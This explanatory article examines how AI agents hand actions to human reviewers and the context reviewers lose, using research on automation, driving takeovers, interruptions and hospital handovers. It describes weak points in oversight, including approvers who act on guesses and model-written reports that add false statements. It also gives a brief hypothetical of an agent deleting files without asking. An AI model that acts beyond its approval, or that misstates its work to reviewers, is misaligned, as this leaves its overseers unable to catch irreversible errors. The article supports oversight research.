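# Handing AI actions to a human reviewer: what context the person needs, and what is lost without it

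## What happens when an agent hands an action to a person?

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools. It runs commands, edits files, fills in web forms or sends messages, and checks the result of each step before choosing the next. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about the agents they use at work. The study excluded programs that only suggest the rest of a line of code, because they are not agents in this sense.

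Agents often stop for a person because they need permission or an answer, have finished, or are stuck. In this handover, the person receives a decision or a task, along with whatever information comes with it. The reviewer is the person who must then judge the agent's action or result, and may or may not have set the agent's task.

The time an agent works alone before handing an action to a person varies widely. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) puts the length of agents' tasks at a few minutes to a few hours. Everyday stretches of work are much shorter. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a median of about 45 seconds between when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, starts working and when it stops. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026. These figures cover only Claude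 Code, which people use mostly for software.

Anthropic also had its model Claude sort the reasons for half a million stops. In 35% of them the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, in 12% it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it requested approval or confirmation before acting.

### The trace, and an invented example

While an agent works, most products show some record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) calls this record the trace. It can include the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, references, and browser screenshots. Coding agents add the exact commands and their results. Surveys of the field treat the trace as a tool for debugging and evaluation, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out. Helping someone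 decide whether to press "allow" is a different use.

In an invented case, a user tells an agent to free space on a full disk and wants the tax records kept. After three hours and 140 steps, the agent asks to delete a 410 GB archive folder. The approval prompt, which holds the action until a person allows or refuses it, shows only the command.

The reviewer cannot see that the user wanted the tax records kept, that the agent judged the folder unused from the dates its files were last opened, or that the agent's search for a backup failed. People seldom open an archive, so its files would have old dates even if it were worth keeping. The failed search leaves open whether a second copy exists. Even a reviewer who set the task would have to remember the tax records unprompted, three hours later, and work out whether the folder holds any.

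### Approval, review and takeover

Handovers occur on three occasions: approval before an action, review of finished work, and takeover of an unfinished task.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes approval as a sequence in which the system pauses an action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and proceeds accordingly. Depending on the product, the reviewer may have to approve whole plans, edits to a file, or the agent's requests for wider permissions (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

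Asking about every step would defeat the purpose of an agent, so designers need a rule for when to ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending emails or buying something. It also advises more scrutiny when an action affects other people or is new to the agent in that setting. The deletion in the disk-space case would need approval simply because it is irreversible. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of nearly a million agent tool calls (single uses of a tool) as irreversible. At that rate, a run of 140 steps would contain about one, though such actions are probably spread very unevenly across runs.

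Some designs avoid the question by preferring actions that people can undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests drafts, dry runs and recycle bins. That helps with many deletions but does little for this one, since files in a recycle bin on the same disk still take up space.

In a **review of finished work**, the reviewer checks an answer, a file or a set of code changes that the agent has delivered. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked about this form of oversight more than any other, and they rarely watched an agent while it worked. The reviewer can usually choose when to look, but the agent has already acted. If it had deleted the folder without asking and reported 410 GB of free space, even a careful reviewer could only look for a way to restore the files.

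Software teams combine review and approval in the pull request, a proposal to merge finished changes into a shared project. The agent has already done its work, but the changes take effect only when a person accepts them.

In a takeover, the person has to carry on with the task. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, lets the user interrupt the agent at any point, act directly in the browser the agent was using, and then give control back. In one example from Mozannar and colleagues, an agent is booking a shuttle to work, and the employee steps in to pick a different seat. The interface reminds the user to tell the agent about any changes, because the agent needs context when it resumes, just as the person did when taking over.

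*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes a customer service agent, built with Microsoft Copilot Studio, that can pass a conversation to a human representative together with its history and the relevant variables. The documentation does not describe any test of whether the representative has understood them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measures that come closer to testing this, including the time until the person acknowledges the handover and the time until they have competent control. Between those two points, the person is formally in charge but does not yet know what is going on.

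The occasions differ in how long the reviewer has, what the reviewer can still prevent, and who does the rest of the work.

| | Approval before an action | Review of finished work | Takeover of an unfinished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | As long as the paused run can wait | Usually the reviewer's choice | Often short: a customer is waiting, or a web page will expire |
| **Can the person still stop the action?** | Yes, the one on hold | No, unless it takes effect only on acceptance | Later actions yes, earlier ones no |
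| **Must the person continue the work?** | No, the agent resumes | Only to repair what is wrong | Yes |

### Cold restarts

A cold restart is a review that begins without the context built up during the run, so the reviewer must rebuild that context or decide without it. The phrase comes from computing, where a program that starts cold has nothing in memory from its earlier work. Researchers who study people use other names for the same thing. An operator who is "out of the loop" no longer takes an active part in controlling a system and has lost track of its state. "Resumption cost" is the extra time or effort needed to return to a task after an interruption, which experimenters have measured in people resuming control of many kinds of work.

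Some reviewers never had the context because a colleague set the task. Others had it and lost it, which happens easily because much of an agent's appeal is being able to leave it to work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, and eight wanted to leave it running, do something else and come back to review. One participant said it was hard to go back after missing a point at the time.

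A restart can be cold even when every fact is recorded somewhere. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on web-search agents, gives a simple example. An agent sorts a shop's results by price, filters them by location and reports an answer with a link. The link may open the page without the sorting or the filter, so the user has to set both again before checking the answer. The reconstruction cost is the time and effort this work takes. In the disk-space case, a complete trace would contain the failed backup search, but the reviewer would need more than twenty minutes to read all 140 steps at ten seconds each.

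### Situation awareness

A reviewer who comes in without context lacks what researchers who study pilots and plant operators call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who first formally defined it in 1988, distinguishes three levels.

- **Perception** is noticing the relevant facts. The reviewer sees that the agent's search for a backup failed.
- **Comprehension** is understanding what the facts mean for the goal. The reviewer realises that an archive which may hold tax records is not spare space, whatever its access dates.
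- **Projection** is foreseeing what comes next. The reviewer expects that the command will free 410 GB and that, if no second copy exists, the files will be gone for good.

The bare command in the prompt gives the reviewer only part of the first level. A reviewer could correctly read the command and predict that it will free the space, yet still approve the loss of the one thing the user wanted to keep.

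In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that at each decision an approver must keep in mind the agent's goals, earlier actions, present state and plan, and also anticipate unintended outcomes. This covers all of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, and they argue that current interfaces do not help people keep track of this much.

Critics of situation awareness mainly object that the concept is circular. An investigator sees a bad decision, concludes that the operator had lost situation awareness, and then uses that loss to explain the decision. The objection is fair when nobody measured awareness separately from the outcome. It applies less to using the three levels as a checklist of what a reviewer needs to know, which is all the disk-space case requires.

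### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Concern about people who must step in after long inactivity is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong. Automating the easy parts of the work can make the remaining parts more difficult.

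Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. A practiced operator changes the output of a process with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet a takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

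The person taking over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system at once has no time to do so, and acts on what Bainbridge called "minimum information". Continuous watching is a poor substitute for this preparation. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens.

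Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results, and reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. The distinction is a good one, but theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on lost skill consists of self-reports and early findings. It is still unclear whether years of work with agents will make reviewers less capable.

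The argument about knowledge of the moment does not depend on such evidence. It applies from the first day, because even a fully skilled reviewer who has been away for three hours lacks context that more training would not supply. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about wanting to make a very small change, something like a font size, to code an agent had written, and spending quite a while working out how the code fitted together because they had not written it themselves.

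Most agent reviewers have more time to think than Bainbridge's operators did. She distinguished processes that a plant can simply shut down from those that somebody must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight, and she thought people were impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. Taking over from an agent while a customer is on the line is somewhat like having to keep the aircraft stable, but an agent waiting for approval is more like a plant that has been shut down. The archive folder will still be there tomorrow, so a reviewer who knows there is something to check can take the time to check it.

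## What does it cost a person to arrive in the middle of a task?

A reviewer who has been away has to find out where the task stands before judging anything. No one appears to have timed this directly for people reviewing AI agents, but researchers have measured similar delays in operators whose automation fails, drivers who take back control of a car, and people who return to interrupted work. These delays range from about two seconds to more than half an hour, partly because the studies stopped timing at very different points.

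### Operators whose automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested what happens when people rely on an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules, and then lose it. Participants worked on a simulated navigation task. Some made every decision themselves, some left every decision to the system, and others used one of several arrangements in between, including one in which the system acted only with the person's consent. When the system failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness than people who had worked by hand. The harm was smaller with the intermediate arrangements.

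Under full automation, people still noticed the information on the display but understood less of what it meant for the task. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern when they tested the helmsman's awareness several times during each simulated voyage of a coastal trading vessel in the Baltic Sea. Autopilot and a high workload each reduced awareness, especially the ability to anticipate what would happen next. If the same holds for agents, adding facts to an approval prompt may not be enough, because the reviewer also has to see what the facts imply.

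Experiments since 1995 mostly agree that more automation leaves people less prepared to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which more automation went with less workload and better routine performance, but with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance once the person had to take over. The average rank correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for situation awareness, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect ordering. The two negative correlations were barely statistically significant, and in a few of the experiments awareness held steady or even rose. The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. AI agents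 choose actions and also carry them out.

Griffiths and colleagues tested 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Half used automation that only highlighted pairs of aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths. These students decided whether each pair would come too close and, if so, moved one of the aircraft. For the other half, the automation moved the aircraft itself. Each student met 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions. The automation handled 24 correctly and missed six, which the student had to notice and resolve. Students whose automation only highlighted aircraft resolved the missed conflicts faster.

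Students also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or busier than usual for them. They resolved more when they trusted the automation more than they usually did. But in an earlier experiment by the same group, responses slowed as trust rose, so it is unsettled how trust relates to performance.

These participants sat in front of the same screen throughout, and some still lost track because something else was making the decisions. A person who goes to lunch while an agent works loses track of at least as much. However, the students' response times include the time they took to notice that anything was wrong. An approval prompt removes that delay by pointing to the action in question, but a person reviewing finished work usually has to find the error as well as understand it.

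### Drivers who take back control

When a partly automated car meets something it cannot handle, it may signal the driver to take over. The driver usually needs a few seconds to respond, and this delay is called the takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared average takeover times from 129 studies of cars at level 2 or above on the SAE automation scale. At level 2, the car controls both steering and speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching.

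Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. They took over sooner when alerted by a sound or vibration than when the request was purely visual or there was no request. Age had no consistent effect. When the average time was longer, times also varied more between drivers. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with times about 65% shorter.

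In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers may have needed much longer than the mean time to take over, and that collisions come from these outliers. They add that the meta-analysis covered how long drivers took but not how well they then drove.

A driver can have both hands on the wheel before understanding why the car handed back control. The finding about urgency illustrates this. Drivers act sooner in an emergency because they have to, but as far as anyone knows, they don't understand the road any faster than other drivers. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. Similarly, when an approver clicks "allow" after four seconds, the click shows when they responded but gives little evidence of what they had understood by then. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial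 Services* proposes timing acknowledgement and competent control separately for this reason.

Some driving research looks at how well drivers understand the situation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, concluded that drivers who do other things while the car drives have poorer situation awareness than drivers in manual control. It also noted that highly automated cars, "for better or worse", let drivers do those other things, whereas drivers using cruise control still have to attend to the road. Agents are more like highly automated cars in this respect, since people use them largely so they can do something else.

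Remote operators help stuck vehicles from a control centre. Unlike a driver who looks up, they have not been in the car, and they may never have seen it before the call comes in. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* argues that they start out of the loop, have to work out what caused the problem, and face a potentially hazardous delay while doing so. Their situation is the closest match in the driving research to that of a reviewer who did not set the agent's task.

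### People who return to interrupted work

Psychologists who study interruptions measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action back in the original task. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured it in 96 students who were playing a planning game. The students had to send simulated tanks to a series of destinations with enough fuel and ammunition, while using as few resources as possible. Ten times in each 20-minute block, the computer replaced the game with another task, classifying objects on a radar screen as friendly or hostile. After 30 to 45 seconds, the game came back exactly as they had left it, except that the mouse pointer had moved to a corner and the window they had been using was no longer active.

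After an interruption of well under a minute, students took 3.8 seconds to make their next move, twice the 1.9 seconds they took between moves when nobody interrupted them.

Altmann and Trafton explain this with a theory called memory for goals. A task's goals are highly active in memory while someone works on it, but they fade once the person turns to something else, and the new task's goals become stronger by comparison. To resume, the person needs a cue that brings the old goal back, such as a half-finished order on the screen. The cue works only if the person linked it to the goal before leaving. The theory therefore predicts that a short warning will help, because it gives people time to look at the screen and memorize what they were about to do.

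The experiments tested this by warning students two, four, six or eight seconds before the interruption. During the warning, half the students could still see the game and the others saw a blank screen. Seeing the game made no difference with two or four seconds of warning. With six seconds the result was borderline, and with eight seconds the students who could see the game resumed reliably faster.

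The support for the theory is weaker than that summary suggests. In the four experiments combined, the benefit of seeing the screen fell just short of statistical significance. The gap at eight seconds also seems to have appeared because the students with blank screens became slower, whereas the theory predicts that those who could see the screen would become faster. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge that this may have been chance. They also mention a rival explanation, that people returning to a crowded display have to read it again, and their game could not distinguish this from their theory.

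Other experiments also suggest that cues help people resume a task. In *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption*, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were carrying out their solutions to the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. People resumed faster if they could prepare before the break, and recovery was harder when the experimenters changed the visual cues during the interruption. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) showed that people take longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. A demanding interruption presumably leaves less opportunity to rehearse the old goal. Their interruptions lasted at most one minute, so the results don't show how much more a person forgets in three hours.

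Salvucci (2010), in *On reconstruction of task context after interruption*, criticizes theories of how people resume interrupted tasks for relying almost exclusively on memory. This criticism applies to someone returning to an agent, because much of what the person needs was never in their memory and has to come from the screen.

### Programmers at the start of a session

Laboratory games last an hour or so, and everything the player needs is on one screen. Programming is closer to the work that people now give to agents. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber (2009) analysed nearly 10,000 recorded work sessions from 85 programmers, most of whom had volunteered to let a tool log their activity. They counted a new session after any gap of at least 15 minutes without activity in the programming software, and measured how long the programmer then took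 to make the first change to the code.

Programmers made their first change within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. They clearly spent some of this time searching for context. The software recorded in detail how 12 programmers moved through the code, and they made their first change without visiting any other part of the code in only 7.5% of sessions. They typically looked at two to 12 places first, seven on average.

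Programmers went back to the last piece of code they had edited in only 17% of sessions, so the place where work stopped was usually a poor guide to where it should continue. When they did go back to it, they made a change within a minute in 35% of cases. Parnin and Rugaber suggest that the code itself reminded the programmers of what they had been doing.

The half-hour delays may include more than recovery time. The logs don't show whether a programmer is returning to an old task or thinking about a new one, and some of the longest delays probably come from debugging, where programmers investigate before they edit anything. Parnin and Rugaber therefore treat their figures as an upper bound. The logs also don't record activity outside the programming software, so a "break" may have been a web search for example code.

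Programmers commonly say that they need at least 15 minutes to get back into their work. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* reports a similar figure from interviews, but notes that there is less evidence for programmers than for office workers. The figure is plausible as a rough estimate, but multiplying it by the number of times an agent stops would not give a reliable measure of the time lost.

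DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on several forms of notes to resume interrupted work. Such notes are harder to prepare when working with an agent. A programmer who stops halfway through a function can write down what the next line should do, but a user who leaves an agent running does not know what it will have found, or what it will ask, three hours later.

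### How the context goes missing

These losses combine in the disk-space case from the previous section. The instruction to keep the tax records was one sentence among others, and nothing reminds the user of it during the next three hours of other work. According to the theory of memory for goals, the instruction fades from memory as the other work takes its place.

The approval prompt shows a command and the name of an archive folder. The words "tax records" would probably remind the user of the instruction at once, but the folder's name may not, because the user never connected the two. The students in Altmann and Trafton's experiment came back to almost the same screen they had left, while this user comes back to a screen that shows none of the original conversation.

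The situation has also changed. The students' game stood still while they were away, but the agent kept working, and its search for a backup failed. A user who accurately remembers how things stood at the start may now be wrong, for instance in believing that a second copy still exists. Hodgetts and Jones found that people had more trouble recovering their goal when the visual cues had changed. A changed fact may be worse than a changed screen, because the person can trust an outdated memory and see no reason to check it.

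The user still has to answer, so they fill the remaining gaps with assumptions, such as that the agent has checked for a backup, or that it would not have picked the folder unless it was old. Takeover times and resumption lags do not capture this guessing, because a person who guesses can respond very quickly. That people guess in this way is an inference from the other findings, although the errors people make show signs of it. Altmann and Trafton mention that an interruption during takeoff can make pilots lose their place in a checklist and believe that a step is complete. *Programmer, Interrupted* cites estimates that interrupted office tasks take twice as long and contain twice as many errors.

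More review time does not fix a wrong assumption that nobody notices. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that the backup exists has no reason to check for it, and will approve the deletion just as confidently even after an hour of review.

### The person who set the task and the person who did not

Memory for goals applies only to someone who once had the goal in mind. The user in the disk-space case has a faded memory that the right cue can restore, so a short reminder may be enough. A colleague who handles the approval instead has no memory to restore, so a message that works well as a reminder can be nearly useless to them. The words "keep the tax records" would still help as new information, but the colleague may also need to know which years matter, who uses the archive and whether the office keeps paper copies.

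The distinction between returning to a task and arriving new to it is less clear in practice, because even the person who set the task is new to most of what the agent did. They know the purpose but have not seen the failed search or how the agent reasoned from the file dates. Interruption experiments mostly leave this out, since people return to their own work where they stopped. A returning user needs a reminder of the goal and a full account of the run.

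The colleague knows little about the task but is likely to realise this and may ask questions. The user, who does know the task, can easily overestimate how current that knowledge is. It is an open question which of them makes more mistakes when judging an agent's action, and the answer may depend on how much changed during the run.

### What carries over to agents

The finding that carries over best to software agents is that people lose their grasp of a task when an automated system makes the decisions. It has appeared in navigation, air traffic control and shipping, with different displays and kinds of participant, and there is no obvious reason why software agents should be an exception. Cues probably help here too, at least for people who return to a task they set themselves. The lesson from the driving studies that a fast response does not prove understanding probably also applies.

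These times are only analogies for how long a reviewer would need. The resumption lag of 3.8 seconds was measured in a game in which players normally move every two seconds, and it ends with the first click, whether or not the player has fully recovered the plan. Takeover times depend on how soon the car will hit something. A reviewer with a paused agent and a free afternoon is under neither kind of pressure. The programmers' delays come closest to what a reviewer of an agent's code might face, but they include some time spent on new work, which makes them too high. Most of the programmers were also presumably returning to code they knew, so the delays would be too low for someone reading an agent's code for the first time.

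The driver and the reviewer also get their information from different places. A driver who looks up can see most of what they need through the windscreen, because the driver mainly needs to know where the other cars are now. The reviewer of the deletion needs to know what happened earlier, and the failed backup search left no mark on the folder. It appears only in the trace, as one step among 140, and reading that long text record takes much longer than looking at the road.

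A driver who lacks context manoeuvres late or clumsily. A reviewer with hours available can avoid the equivalent mistake by reading, but that takes working time, and the reviewer can also skip the reading and approve anyway. Reviewing also interrupts the person's own work. Someone who is writing a report when the prompt appears has to pick up the agent's task, then pick up the report again. With several agents running, this switching could take up a good part of the day, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

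As of October 2026, no published study appears to measure directly how difficult it is for a person to return to a running AI agent. The 2025 experiment by Griffiths and colleagues concerns students and simulated aircraft. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code show how long the agent works before it stops, not how long the person then needs to catch up. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed participants who described the difficulty of going back, and their remarks make the problem believable but don't quantify it. A direct test would compare people who follow an agent's run with people who arrive only at the end, and have both groups make the same decision.

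## What information should be handed over?

A reviewer who first sees an agent's task three hours in has much the same problem as a hospital doctor starting a night shift, who has a few minutes to learn about each patient other doctors have treated all day. Hospitals have tested ways to structure these handovers on thousands of patients. Nothing comparable seems to exist yet for AI agents, so the hospital results are the best place to start.

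### The five parts of I-PASS

The best-tested structure is I-PASS, whose letters stand for the five parts of the conversation:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is, and how urgently they may need attention.
- **Patient summary:** why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan.
- **Action list:** what the incoming doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
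- **Synthesis by receiver:** the incoming doctor restates the main points, so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

SBAR, another common hospital structure, covers the situation, its background, an assessment and a recommendation. Both structures require the outgoing person to explain what the facts mean and what should happen next. Air traffic controllers use lists with less explanation. One called PRAWNS, described in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026), gives facts such as the runway in use and the air pressure, and relies on the incoming controller to know why they matter. That works among experts who do the same job, but many reviewers of agents are less prepared.

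### The 2014 hospital study

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the main test of I-PASS, in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, researchers counted errors on children's wards for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS to the junior doctors, and then counted again for the same six months of the following year. The two counts covered 10,740 admissions. Research nurses looked for errors in patients' records five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then judged each suspected error without knowing which period it came from.

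Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed the patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm that did not result from an error barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8, which makes it less likely that the second group of patients was easier to treat. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

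These are large improvements, but the study compared each hospital only with its own past, so it cannot rule out that errors would have fallen anyway. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013, so a single outside event is an unlikely explanation. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, which may have affected how many they found.

The study also cannot show how much the five headings contributed. The doctors attended a two-hour workshop, practised in role plays and received feedback from senior colleagues who watched their handovers, and the hospitals also ran a poster campaign. The same training with a different list might have worked just as well.

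Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the others, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although that could be chance. The largest fall at any hospital was from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that hospital the overall fall would be about 17%. Medication errors, the most common kind, hardly changed.

Some later work also found a clearer effect on what people pass on than on patient outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 705 handovers. Eighteen months after the I-PASS intervention, eight of the nine elements checked had improved, but readmissions and complications showed no significant difference. By contrast, *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017), a summary on the US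 government patient safety site PSNet, reports that standard protocols increased the amount of information people passed on and improved patient outcomes, although handovers could take longer and people still left things out.

Busy doctors also gradually stop following the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes this as the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites an earlier study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. Compliance is easier to enforce with agents, because software can withhold an approval prompt until every field is filled in, though checking that the entries are true is much harder than checking that they exist.

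### What doctors leave out

People who hand over without a structure tend to omit the same kinds of things. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) studied 30 hospital doctors in Geneva during a simulated Friday evening shift. Each doctor took over four patients, dealt with a nurse's calls, including some about two new patients, and then handed all six to a colleague. Only two of the doctors had ever been trained in handovers. Three senior doctors agreed on what was essential for each case.

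On average, the participants passed on 52% of the essential items, and only 37% of what they said was on the experts' list. The supervisors, who had about six and a half years more experience, did no better than the junior doctors. Nearly every handover began with the patient's history. About half ended with how sick the patient was, which I-PASS puts first.

In 54% of handovers, the doctor did not mention anything that might go wrong. Some of these omissions were reasonable, since the experts listed no such warnings for three of the study's eight cases. But in three cases where the experts did expect a warning, only 27% to 36% of doctors gave one. An agent that only summarises its work may also report mostly what has already happened. This is a guess, but it is a good reason to ask for the risks separately.

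Huber and colleagues also repeat a common claim, that poor handovers cause 80% of serious medical errors. Its earliest source appears to be a 2010 press release from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The Commission estimated that 80% of serious errors "involve" miscommunication at handover, which is weaker than saying that poor handovers cause them, and it cited no study. In Relias Media's *Tackling hand-off communications*, a project leader at the Commission pointed to its database of serious incidents, which lists communication breakdowns as a leading cause but does not establish the 80% figure.

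PSNet's *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to* (2019) summarises a systematic review in which communication errors were common in only three of 42 articles. This does not settle what share of errors handovers cause either, since a doctor may omit a treatment because nobody mentioned it at handover. That share is unknown, but the case for structuring handovers does not depend on it.

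### Scoring a report by the searching it saves

Bishop and colleagues tried to measure directly which of two handover reports is better, something that counting errors on a ward cannot show. They had 13 students play a video game set on a floor plan resembling a hospital's. Five patients each needed a series of things, such as a medicine from a storeroom and then a message from a particular colleague. The students had ten minutes, too little time to finish, and had to play a two-minute memory game halfway through. They then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who knew nothing about the game.

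The game also kept a log of where each student went and what they collected or delivered. By design, the log left out what the characters said, so only the student knew what a patient had asked for. From each of the 13 unfinished games, the researchers obtained five reports:

- the student's own report;
- a report from the log alone;
- a short reconciled report, which combined the log with the student's account and covered only what the successor still needed;
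- a long reconciled report, which covered everything known from the two sources;
- a direct synthesis, in which a language model received both sources and wrote the report in one go.

To reconcile the sources, a language model first turned the student's text into simple statements, such as that Oliver is in room 2. Software put the log into the same form and matched the two sets. It labelled each statement as confirmed by both sources, present in only one, or in conflict. It also removed outdated statements, such as that a patient needed a medicine they had since received. A language model then wrote the report from the remaining statements.

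Bishop and colleagues scored the reports by how much searching they would save. For each patient, a successor has to know where the patient is, what the patient needs and where to get it. Each fact the report leaves out requires a certain amount of searching. A correct fact saves all of that searching, and a vague one saves part of it. For example, a report that narrows four possible rooms down to two saves half. Each false statement adds to a separate misinformation penalty.

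The short reconciled reports saved a median of 548.64 cost units, compared with 158.87 for the students' own reports. They also saved significantly more than reports from the log alone. Their median misinformation cost was 45.67, compared with 135.67 for the students' reports. Most of the remaining false statements were details that students had misremembered and that could not be checked against the log. Direct synthesis by a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, saved about as much searching as the short reconciled reports, but its misinformation cost was 180.0 because it repeated the students' mistakes and added many of its own.

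### Missing facts and false facts

For an overall comparison, Bishop and colleagues combined the two scores:

**combined cost = (search cost without a report − search cost saved) + 3 × misinformation cost**

The part in brackets is the searching the successor still has to do. Misinformation counts triple because someone who believes a false statement goes to the wrong place and then has to search anyway. The researchers chose this weight by hand and did not base their statistical conclusions on it.

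Suppose searching without any report takes 100 units of effort. Report A saves 70 units but contains false statements that waste 15. Misinformation counts three times, so A's total is (100 − 70) + 3 × 15 = 75. Report B saves only 50 units but contains nothing false, so its total is 50. B is better because its total is lower, even though A is more informative. If misinformation counted only once, A would be better, with a total of 45 to B's 50.

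The right weight therefore depends on the decision. In the disk-space case, if the report doesn't mention a backup, the reviewer can ask whether there is one. If it wrongly claims that there is, the reviewer may approve the loss of the only copy. For irreversible actions, a weight of three is probably too low.

On this combined measure, the log alone did better than either kind of reconciled report, because it contained almost no false statements. The researchers also repeated two of the conditions with a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra.

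| Type of report | Median combined cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Student's own | 1,150.51 |
| Direct synthesis, small model | 773.20 |
| Short reconciled, small model | 370.21 |
| Long reconciled, small model | 361.20 |
| Log alone, small model | 274.70 |
| Short reconciled, newer model | 233.20 |
| Direct synthesis, newer model | 203.20 |

With the newer model, direct synthesis did slightly better than reconciliation, so most of the structured method's advantage had gone. (Elsewhere, Bishop and colleagues call this comparison untested, although they report its results.) They argue that the structured method is still useful because a person can inspect where each statement came from and where the sources disagreed. That is a reasonable argument for using it in important decisions, but it is separate from the quality of the report.

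The scores probably undervalue the students' own reports, because the scoring counted only facts about the current state of the game. On average, 35% of the clauses in the reports contained strategy, warnings and other advice, such as remembering which medicines patients had needed because they would need them again. The share ranged from 0% to 66%.

The main gap is that nobody read the reports and then continued the game, so the savings are only estimated from the game's map and rules, for only 13 games. The hospital study counted what happened to real patients but could not isolate the effect of any particular information. Bishop and colleagues did not measure whether the information they isolated helped anyone.

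### When an agent writes the report

In the game, a person was leaving and the log had a deliberate gap. An agent's log usually has fewer gaps, and it can contain the user's exact instructions and every command with its result. A report written from the log alone may therefore work better for an agent than it did in the game. Any log will still lack some things, such as which tax years matter or that the user keeps old receipts in a folder with an unhelpful name. The agent can only point out that it does not know them.

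The misinformation results suggest splitting the writing of the report between software and the agent. Software can copy the user's instruction, the proposed command, the folder's size and the list of earlier changes directly from the log. The agent would write only the parts that need judgement, such as its assumptions and the action's likely effects. This would give it fewer chances to misstate what the log records, though how well it works with reviewers is untested.

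In the game, the short reconciled reports left out completed actions without a measurable loss, because the successor only had to continue from there. An approver, however, also needs to know what the agent has already changed, because an earlier change may make the next one more dangerous. If the agent had already deleted another copy of the archive, that would be the most important fact in the report.

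*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a handover for agents that are about to fail. A second, smaller agent watches the first and calls in a person if the first agent keeps repeating an action, takes unusually long or meets a task that needs careful judgement. The person receives the whole conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task, and a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped. This information suits someone taking over the task, but someone approving the agent's next action would also need to know what the action would change and what the agent had assumed. They would also have to search the conversation for relevant details, such as a sentence about tax records.

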